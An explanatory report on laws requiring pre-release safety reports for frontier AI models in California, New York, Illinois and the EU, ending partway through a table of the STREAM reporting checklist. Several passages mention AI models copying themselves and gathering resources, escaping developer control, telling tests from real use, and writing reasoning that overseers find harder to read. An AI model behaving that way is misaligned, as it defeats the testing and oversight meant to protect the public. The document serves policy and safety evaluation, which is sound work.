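# Mandatory safety and security reports for frontier AI models before release: what they should contain and how useful they are

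## What a pre-release safety report is and why governments began to require one

A pre-release safety report describes what an AI model can do, what harm it could cause and what its developer has done to prevent that harm. The developer issues it before or when the model is released. AI companies wrote such reports voluntarily for several years, usually calling them "system cards" or "model cards". Since January 2026, California has required them from developers of the most powerful models. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The European Union has its own rules, under which developers send the fullest version to a regulator. The term "pre-release report" covers all of these documents.

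### One model, from training to publication

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a convenient example because OpenAI described most of the stages in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and the attached system card. OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next word in a large body of internet text, then trained it further towards answers that human raters preferred. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's involvement or controls. GPT-4 was among the most capable models of its day, which policy documents call frontier models. The California and New York laws have since defined a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

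GPT-4's training ended in August 2022, and that month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to try to provoke harmful behaviour from the model, a practice known as red teaming. More than 50 took part, from fields including nuclear risk and education. OpenAI also ran automated tests to measure how readily the model produced hate speech or advice on self-harm. The Alignment Research Center, an outside non-profit group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. This was a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm.

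Such a result means little until someone has decided what level of dangerous ability calls for stronger protection. That level is called a capability threshold. Companies set their thresholds in a safety framework, a standing document on how they will assess and limit severe risks. OpenAI had not published one when GPT-4 came out and adopted one later in 2023. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the early frameworks typically included tests meant to draw out a model's full ability, a schedule for running them, and conditions for halting development or release.

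Anthropic had set a threshold for stronger protection at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company could not rule out that the model needed the stronger protection, so it added that protection. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies made the same choice that year.

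The protections are called safeguards. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed some sexual material from the training data, trained the model to refuse requests for illicit advice, and built classifiers that help its staff spot misuse. The system card compares an early version of the model, which had few of these safeguards, with the launched version. OpenAI judged the launched version significantly safer but said many risks remained. It ran a last round of internal attacks on the model on 10 March 2023 and released it days later. OpenAI had put no threshold on record, so readers could not tell what finding would have stopped the launch.

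OpenAI published a system card with the model. A system card is a company's description of a model's abilities, tests, risks and limits. OpenAI acknowledged that this one did not cover image inputs or versions that customers had trained further, that the sample outputs were hand-picked, and that most of the expert testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries.

### What the developer knows and others do not

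For about seven months, only OpenAI and the testers it had invited knew how GPT-4 behaved without its safeguards, including that it gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal acts. Customers and the public learned this from OpenAI on launch day. They could try only the launched version, so they could not repeat the comparison behind the claim that the safeguards had made a large difference.

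Pre-release reports are meant to address this gap in knowledge, which voluntary publication had only partly closed. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 leading developers on what they disclosed. The developers averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about measures against them.

### From model cards to a legal duty

Reports of this kind existed before frontier AI models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one or two pages. The aim was to show whether a model made more errors for some groups of people than for others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate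 errors on darker-skinned women. The documentation for such models gave buyers little warning. The proposed card has nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data and test results broken down by group. In an example card for a smile detector, the breakdown showed that the model's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other people.

Mitchell and colleagues also recognised that a card is only as reliable as the person who writes it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and they wanted third-party audits and adversarial testing as well as cards.

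OpenAI named model cards as an inspiration for the GPT-4 system card. A model card for a smile detector records how well it does its one task and for whom, but a general-purpose model can be used for many tasks, and much of the worry is about what a malicious user could do with it. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the 2018 model card template has a section for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety tests or risk assessments. Companies therefore had no common format for reporting these tests and assessments, which later interested legislators most.

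Governments first asked companies to promise public safety reports. In July 2023, several companies made the pledges set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to publish a report for every significant new public release more powerful than the models then available. Each report would cover the safety evaluations, the model's main limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could withhold results on dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, and they intended the pledges to last until regulation covering the same issues took effect.

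The British government pressed for the other document, the safety framework. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it encouraged companies to publish their safety policies, arguing in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) that openness could increase public trust and spread good practice. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk before a summit in France early the following year, and not to develop or deploy a model if no measure could keep its risk below those thresholds. Companies could withhold information that would increase risk, and commercial secrets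 if the harm from disclosing them would outweigh the benefit to society. They were still to share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments.

Together, the 2023 and 2024 pledges covered the two main documents that state laws later required, a standing framework and a report for each model. The pledges carried no penalty for companies that broke them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the Seoul pledges in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) and said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

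California's first attempt at such measures went well beyond requiring developers to publish reports. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, build in a means of shutdown, and assess risks and apply safeguards before release, subject to outside audit. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee the field. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, and said that regulation must rest on evidence about where AI abilities were heading. He agreed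 with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Newsom then asked three scholars to lead a working group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Under the motto "trust but verify", the report argues that policy should draw on what developers know about their own models, but that someone independent should be able to check their claims because they have a commercial interest in them. Bommasani and colleagues support this with two historical cases. By the 1950s, robust evidence showed that smoking caused lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, yet the companies paid for campaigns that stressed doubt. When regulation came in 1966, it required only a one-line warning on the packet. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such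 projections speculative.

The authors expressly decline to attribute the same motives to AI companies. The parallel is also limited because tobacco and oil companies hid fairly conclusive knowledge, while AI developers have only patchy knowledge of their own models. Bommasani and colleagues argue for outside evaluators largely because developers alone cannot fully understand the technology's risks. According to Bengio and colleagues, testing before release has since become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use. An honest pre-release report will therefore include a good deal of uncertainty.

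Bommasani and colleagues also address "transparency washing", the fear that disclosure will replace real change in conduct. They reply that public disclosure under clear standards lets journalists, researchers and governments act together on what they find. That is plausible, but it depends on readers having the time, skill and access to do so.

Requiring publication also had political appeal. Legislators faced what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma, in which early rules may be useless or unnecessary but later ones may come after the damage. If companies have to publish, the state does not have to decide how safe is safe enough, and it gets evidence for stricter rules if they prove necessary. In July 2025 Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, along these lines. The announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented it as turning the companies'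 voluntary pledges into law, on equal terms for all of them. Newsom signed it that September.

The new law kept a threshold based on computing power, the feature Newsom had criticised, but attached far lighter duties to it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 53* (2025) that the bill set no particular standard for a developer's plans and only required the developer to explain whether and how it dealt with catastrophic risks. An earlier version also required third-party audits, but legislators removed that provision before the final vote, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) note in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. California therefore made publication compulsory but let companies decide whether to have most outside checks.

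### What publication is supposed to achieve

Supporters give at least four reasons for publishing these reports, often without distinguishing between them. Each reason requires different contents, and a report can serve one purpose well but fail at another.

The oldest purpose of these reports is to inform users. Someone choosing a model for a hospital or a law office needs a short, plain account of what it does well and where it fails, and has little use for the details of a bioweapons test. The GPT-4 system card, for example, reported that on OpenAI's internal tests the model scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding false statements about the world in general, and 29 points higher at keeping to a text it had been given.

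Experts who want to check a developer's claims need to know which version of the model the testers used, with what tools, and how they scored the answers. They can't check a report that says only that a model is probably not yet capable of something. Where outsiders did the testing, Bommasani and colleagues want the report to disclose how long and how deep their access was, whether the developer paid them, and what it forbade them to reveal. Letting experts check claims is also the purpose that conflicts most with security, because a full description of a dangerous test can help a reader who intends harm.

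Readers need less technical detail to check whether a company kept its promises, but the report has to show the safety framework's threshold next to the test result, the safeguards the framework required at that level, and whether they were in place on release day. Even a meticulous account of an experiment doesn't help if the company never states which threshold the experiment was meant to test.

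Finally, lawmakers want evidence on whether existing rules are enough and where to direct limited enforcement staff. Company reports have supplied such evidence at least once. Bommasani and colleagues relied on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when they wrote, in June 2025, that the evidence of weapons risk had grown since their March draft, and Wiener quoted that passage in his case for SB 53. But each company used a different scale. OpenAI rated its model's risk "Medium", Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need the safeguards it called ASL-3, and Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning" threshold for cyberattacks. Legislators could tell from these reports that all three companies were growing more concerned, but not which model was the most dangerous.

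## What the laws require a report to contain

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a pre-release report, which it calls a transparency report. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, every frontier developer must include seven basic facts about itself and its model, and large frontier developers must add four summaries about catastrophic risk. These rules fill less than a page, and the law sets no common scale for measuring danger. New York and Illinois have adopted the same eleven items with small changes. The EU's Code of Practice calls for far more detail, but the full report goes to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary or nothing.

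### Which developers have to report

All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would take just over three years to do that many. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer can't keep a model below the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

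A developer's revenue then determines how much it must publish. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York originally defined large developers by computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the March 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, which narrowed the group.

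The revenue test spares small companies the cost of the fuller report, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A start-up could use its investors' money to build a model as capable as any on the market and release it before it had many customers. It could then lawfully publish only the seven basic facts and nothing about catastrophic risk.

### The seven facts every developer must publish

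A developer has to publish its transparency report before or at the same time as it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. In California the report must give:

- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text, images or speech
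- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

None of this is a risk assessment. It would fit on half a page, and most companies would publish nearly all of it anyway to sell the model. Even the short model card Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018 contained more, because it included test results.

A few of the facts have some bearing on safety. A hospital or a school can learn from the intended uses whether the developer had customers like them in mind. The developer may prohibit using the model for weapons work, though readers can't tell from the restriction whether the model would refuse such a request. An outsider who discovers a fault can use the contact details to report it, but this section doesn't require the developer to reply.

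### The four summaries large developers must add

A large frontier developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to meet its safety framework's requirements for the model.

The legal meaning of "catastrophic risk" limits all of this. The harm must be foreseeable and material, and it must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must have done one of the following:

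- given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acted without it in a way that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done the same
- escaped the control of its developer or user

Morrison Foerster confirms that California and New York share this definition, and Illinois uses it too. New York adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

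Many harms commonly associated with AI fall outside the definition. For example, a developer need not summarise its tests for racial bias or for the model's effects on vulnerable users. The single-incident rule also excludes a thousand deaths that each follow a different conversation with the same chatbot. The definition doesn't cover risks from information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer that tests whether its model helps with a dangerous pathogen therefore has to consider how much the model adds to what a determined reader could find elsewhere.

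### What the wording leaves to the company

California requires a developer to summarise only the assessments of catastrophic risk that it conducted under its own safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics: outside standards, capability thresholds, safeguards, review before release, third-party evaluators, updates to the framework, security of model weights, incidents, internal governance, and risks from internal use. The developer must also follow its framework. But California prescribes no particular test and sets no threshold of its own, so the content of the summary depends largely on the framework the developer wrote.

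Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether every model can help with biological weapons, to have an outside laboratory repeat the tests, and to compare the results with a stated threshold. It has to account for each promise when it releases a model, and it breaks the law if it skipped one. A company that promises only to evaluate biological risks "as appropriate", with outside help "where useful", has much less to account for. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less. Publicity pushes the other way, since customers, journalists and competitors can compare the frameworks and ask why one is so thin.

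A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Read literally, this rule lets the company change its framework, release a model under the new terms, and publish those terms weeks later. Until then, readers would be comparing the report with promises that no longer applied.

The law also requires only summaries, with no minimum length or level of detail. A developer might write, "We assessed the model's ability to assist with biological weapons under our framework. It did not reach our threshold. One outside organisation took part." This covers the assessment, the result and the involvement of outsiders, but gives an expert none of the detail needed to check the claim. Developers must report only the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, so they can comply by reporting that there were none, and they do not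 have to publish what any evaluators concluded.

The best protection against an empty summary is a separate rule in the same section, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company could well break that rule if it reported a reassuring average and left out an alarming result, but an accurate report with little in it would probably comply. The rule exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

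The item on "other steps" is the broadest of the four. A framework has to cover safeguards and their review before release, so a developer would use this item to report that it had applied the safeguards it promised and carried out the review. If the framework is specific, comparing it with this item can help an outsider check whether the developer did what it promised. However, the developer can list the steps it took without arguing that its results justified the release.

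Finally, a developer can comply by including the required information in a system card or model card. This avoids a second, repetitive document, and companies that already published long system cards had little to change. But the law sets no order, headings or format, so a reader may have to search a document of a hundred pages or more for one sentence about outside evaluators. California encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in these disclosures. Developers may redact the published version, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety.

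### How New York and Illinois differ

In the findings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, legislators acknowledge that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but say that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information. They concluded that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" were necessary, but then adopted California's seven facts and four summaries, which have no standard format and no common measure of risk.

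California and New York require the same content in transparency reports, but their wording on frameworks differs slightly. A New York developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while a Californian one must describe how it "approaches" each topic. Morrison Foerster describes both the frameworks and the reports as identical. If a court or regulator gave weight to the difference in wording, New York companies would have to write more specific frameworks and account for more in their reports.

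A larger difference may come from the office that the law creates within New York's Department of Financial Services. The office can add reporting or publication requirements by rule, without waiting for the legislature. For example, it could require companies to publish test scores or use a common template. Unless it adds requirements, a report that satisfies California should also satisfy New York. The New York law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI.

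Illinois's SB 315 passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028 and take place once a year, not once per model. Section 10(c) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires a report for every new frontier model and every substantially modified version, with the same eleven items as in California.

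Illinois adds a requirement that large developers provide their four summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". A program could then collect every company's summaries and show them side by side, but the provision does not require companies to use the same headings, tests or units, and the Act's definitions do not include "machine-readable". Illinois also accepts a system card in place of a separate report, but the format rule is in its own paragraph, which the allowance for system cards does not clearly cover. A company that publishes its system card as a PDF may therefore also need to publish the summaries in another format.

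The Illinois law requires companies to publish transparency reports from 1 January 2027, when it takes effect, but does not require a safety framework until a year later. During 2027, large developers will therefore have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should matter little in practice, because a company of that size that releases frontier models will almost certainly need a framework under California's law anyway.

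### How the EU's voluntary Code relates to its binding law

The EU's AI Act binds companies that place general-purpose AI models on the European market. Article 55 imposes extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act requires these companies to assess and mitigate such risks but does not make clear what that involves in practice.

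The Code of Practice sets out the practical details. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, which gives them less administrative work and more legal certainty than other methods. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and find another adequate way to show that they do.

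It is less clear how much legal protection signing the Code gives. CSET describes a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will treat adherence to the Code as a sign of compliance with the Act. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The two descriptions are compatible if regulators can overturn the presumption. A signatory that follows the Code starts from a strong position, but it cannot treat a completed report as proof that it has obeyed the law.

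The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The chairs of the drafting groups assumed that the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of that part of the Code, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They worried that rules designed for the most advanced models would spread to many ordinary ones, so they urged the Commission to raise the threshold, let companies contest the presumption quickly, or look for measures other than computing power.

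The Code also covers a wider range of harms than the state laws. Signatories must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. When they look for possible risks, they also consider matters such as privacy, discrimination and the concentration of power, but a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models.

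### What goes into the EU's Model Report

Signatories to the Code must write a Model Report before they place a model on the market. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 specify what the report must contain.

Measure 7.1 requires the developer to describe how it built the model, what data it used, what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and how people are likely to use it. The developer must also explain how risks and safeguards differ between the versions it offers. The report has to include the developer's specification of how the model should act, including the principles it should follow, which instructions take priority, which topics it should refuse, and the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a user's first message). An official can use the specification to tell whether a troubling answer in a test was a fault or something the developer intended.

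Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it allowed. The developer must also describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and how it decided to go ahead. None of the state laws requires this kind of justification.

Measure 7.3, the longest, covers the evidence. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each evaluation, the developer explains the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation (the work of drawing out the model's full ability) and, where possible, how people performed on the same tasks. It compares the risk from the model at its full ability with the risk once the safeguards are in place. It also states its assumptions and uncertainties, and how much access and what resources it gave its own testers and outside testers.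 An expert would find this information missing from the three-sentence summary on biological weapons in the earlier example.

The developer must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A sample might be a question and its answer, or the full record of the model working through a long task. Random selection matters because a developer that picks its own examples, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4 system card, can pick flattering ones.

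Five samples are enough to show what a test looked like and whether the scoring made sense, but too few to reveal rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of every hundred, five independent random samples have only about a 5% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 samples. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring developers to add any record that materially affects the understanding of a risk, whether or not the random draw picked it. It also lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, ask for a larger random sample. Much will depend on whether the office's staff make such requests.

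Measure 7.3 also requires the report to describe every safeguard and its limitations. The report must identify the kinds of attacker the developer intends to withstand and the security measures it has taken against them. Developers must also outline how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ, and what new safeguards they intend to add. A company would be reluctant to publish such plans, which is one reason for sending the report to an official body.

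Under Measure 7.4, the developer includes any available reports from independent evaluators and outside security reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. The evaluators decide whether to publish their findings. The developer has to explain why it chose its evaluators or, if it used none, justify that under the Code's exceptions. In California, a company can report that no outsider took part without giving a reason.

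Measure 7.5 requires developers to report anything about the model that materially changes the wider risks from AI. One example in the Code is a new design that greatly improves computing efficiency, which might let companies build dangerous models more cheaply. Another is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow, which would weaken any safeguard that relies on reading it.

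Small and medium-sized companies that sign the Code may include less detail in their risk reports, to the extent that their size and capacity require it. California does not require small frontier developers to write a risk report.

### Who gets to read the EU report

The developer must send the Model Report to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the developer is acting in good faith. The developer must then promptly send an interim report explaining why it is proceeding and describing any changes in the wider risk landscape. Officials may therefore receive the argument for release some weeks before the test results that support it.

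The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories must publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the safeguards, but signatories may remove material that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary for a model that meets the Code's criteria for being at least as safe as a suitable reference model.

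Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the company makes the first judgement. It could argue that the AI Office already has the full report and that publishing it would do nothing more to control risk. Critics could reply that outside researchers often find weaknesses that a company and its regulator have missed, so publication is a way to assess risk. They could also cite the signatories' agreement to interpret every measure in light of the Code's aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The Code's wording allows both positions. State law requires large developers to publish their four summaries whether or not publication is necessary, so Europeans may sometimes learn more about a model's risks from a report that California requires than from what the Code requires a company to publish.

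The main differences between the regimes are as follows.

| Regime | Content | Reader | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, since January 2026 | Seven basic facts; large developers add four summaries on catastrophic risk | The public | Models above 10^26 operations; summaries only from developers with revenue above $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same eleven items; a state office may add more by rule | The public | The same thresholds; models with a link to New York; academic research exempt |
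| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | The same eleven items, with the summaries in machine-readable form | The public | The same thresholds |
| EU Code, Model Report | Description of the model, reasons for release, full evaluation results with samples, safeguards, security, outside reports | The AI Office | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
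| EU Code, published summary | High-level results and safeguards, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | The public | The same signatories, except for models that qualify as similarly safe or safer |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies signs of an emerging consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. There is less agreement about the report for each model. American laws require developers to publish a short report, while the Code calls for a long one that goes to officials. Neither gives independent experts a right to see the detailed evidence.

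### What the federal proposals would add

Congress has not yet passed a law on these reports. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo outside audits twice a year, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

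The bill would make transparency reports a national requirement for large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Its main addition is outside review. A new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess companies' practices and their response to the risks they detect, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Readers of a company's report would then have some assurance that a qualified outsider had examined the practices behind it.

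Accounts of the bill's coverage differ. WLRN describes audits and assessments that depend on a company's revenue and resources, while *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes obligations that depend on what a system can do. The difference would matter most to a start-up with a powerful model and few sales, which would face the full rules under a test of ability but might not under a test of revenue.

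In September, Saxena reported that Trahan's office believed the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan has since revised it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the news site Transformer, the revised bill would not override stronger state laws, and neither would two newer proposals. If the bill passed in that form, companies would still have to follow state reporting rules wherever those were stricter.

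The newer proposals go further than disclosure. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Under an approval system, a company would have to use its safety report to persuade an official who could refuse the release, a power that no state law now provides. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July would instead create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If this led to common tests, readers could compare companies' results directly, which the state laws do not make possible.

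None of these proposals was law on 4 December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote of the full House in December. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next, where Democrats will control both chambers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) forecasts that the new majorities will press for rules on frontier models. It reports interest in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. President Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry and has favoured a voluntary accord, which he and the heads of the leading AI companies signed in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the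 accord relies largely on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

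## How dangerous-capability tests should be reported

The state laws let a company summarize a dangerous-capability test in a sentence or two. To check that summary, an expert has to follow each step of the reasoning from the test to the claim about danger: the threat, the task, elicitation, scoring, the human baseline, the threshold and the conclusion. A gap at any step can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Researchers have specified in detail what a report should contain, and company reports now include more of it than they did in 2025, but some important conclusions still rest on steps that readers can't see.

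### From a test to a claim

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a person with little training make a biological weapon. It gives the model 100 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The model answers 62% correctly, and human experts average 55%.

Readers first need to know who the developer has in mind as the attacker, what the attacker wants to make and what stops them now. For example, test questions about failed experiments are relevant if a lack of practical laboratory skill holds novices back. Without this information, readers may mistake a test of textbook facts for a test of whether the model would give an attacker useful help.

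A report also needs to give the number of questions, the answer format and at least one example. If each question offers four choices and one is right, guessing alone scores about 25%. A test that is too easy can hide progress, because a strong model and a stronger one will both score near the top.

To elicit the model's full ability, a developer can let it search the web, give it several attempts, improve the prompts or train it further on similar tasks. The report should state which methods the testers used, which version of the model they tested and whether its safeguards were on. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a determined attacker could get much more out of the model than the testers did.

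The score depends on the grader and the answer key. Errors in the key can limit the score of a very capable model, and AI graders tend to favour models from their own family. If the developer counts refusals as wrong answers, a model that could help but declines to will look incapable, even though an attacker who gets past the refusals could still use its capabilities.

The human baseline is the score people achieve on the same test. Readers need to know how many people took it, what their expertise was, how long they had and whether they could use the internet. Tired or poorly paid experts score lower than they otherwise would, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Using only the world's best specialists makes the model look safer than it is, because a model that scores below them could still greatly help a novice.

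The threshold is the score at which the company would reach a different conclusion. If the company chooses the threshold after seeing the result, it can always set it slightly above that result.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) distinguishes the descriptive statement that a model scored a certain percentage from the normative claim that it is safe enough. A company cannot calculate the second from the first, so it has to explain in the report's conclusion why the score, together with its other evidence, supports the claim. Without that explanation, readers have to trust the company's judgement.

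### What 62 out of 100 can show

The model's 62% is an estimate of how well it would do on questions of this kind in general. The standard error of this estimate is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the proportion of the *n* questions that the model answered correctly. Here it is about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, from about 52% to 72%. The experts' 55% lies inside this interval, so the test does not show that the model beats the experts.

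The result also doesn't rule out that the model is better than the experts, because the interval includes 70%, which would be a large lead. With a test this small, "no significant difference from experts" is weak reassurance. To rule out better-than-expert ability, a company needs the whole interval to lie below 55%.

With 500 questions and the same score, the interval would narrow to about 58% to 66%, putting the model clearly above 55%. Running the same 100 questions five times would not achieve this, because it would average out the luck in individual attempts but not the luck in which questions the test includes.

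These calculations treat the expert average as exact. If it comes from 12 people whose scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, it has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Allowing for both sources of error, the model's lead on the 500-question test is 7 points, give or take 8, so the result is uncertain again. With 50 experts, the margin would shrink to about 5 points and the lead would be clear. A company that spends heavily on questions but recruits only a handful of experts may learn less than it expects.

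The developer returns to the 100 questions and improves the elicitation by letting the model search the scientific literature and spending a few weeks on better prompts. The score rises to 74%, with an interval of about 65% to 83%. The model is now clearly ahead, even with only 12 experts in the baseline.

Suppose the company had decided in advance to add stronger safeguards at a score of 70%. It could truthfully publish "The model scored 62%, below our threshold of 70%" without telling readers that a few weeks' work on better methods raises the score to 74%. Readers would be equally misled whether the company left out the 74% result or never tried those methods. If the report also stated that the model had one attempt, a standard prompt and no web access, an expert could see that 62% probably understated the model's ability.

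Omitting the method can also exaggerate the danger. If the model's higher score came from counting a question as correct when any of five attempts succeeded, comparing it with experts who had one attempt each would be unfair. Allowing five attempts is realistic only if an attacker could recognise the right answer among them.

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports" (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), turns these requirements into a checklist for written tests of chemical and biological ability. The team began with gaps they had noticed in company reports, then revised the draft after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report earns half a point on each of the 28 criteria for meeting the minimum, and a full point for also meeting the further requirements.

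| Group | Criterion | Minimum | Further requirements for full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Relevance | The ability tested, the type of attacker and the route to harm | Why the test suits that threat, and its main limits |
| | Weight of the result | Whether a score could be strong evidence for or against the dangerous ability | The score ranges that would count, the reason for them, and whether the company set them before the test |
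| | Example | One question and answer, with dangerous parts removed | Whether the example is typical |
| Test and scoring | Size | Number of questions the model answered | If this was a selection, the size of the full test and the method of selection |
| | Format | Form of the answers | Unusual scoring rules and departures from the test designer's method |
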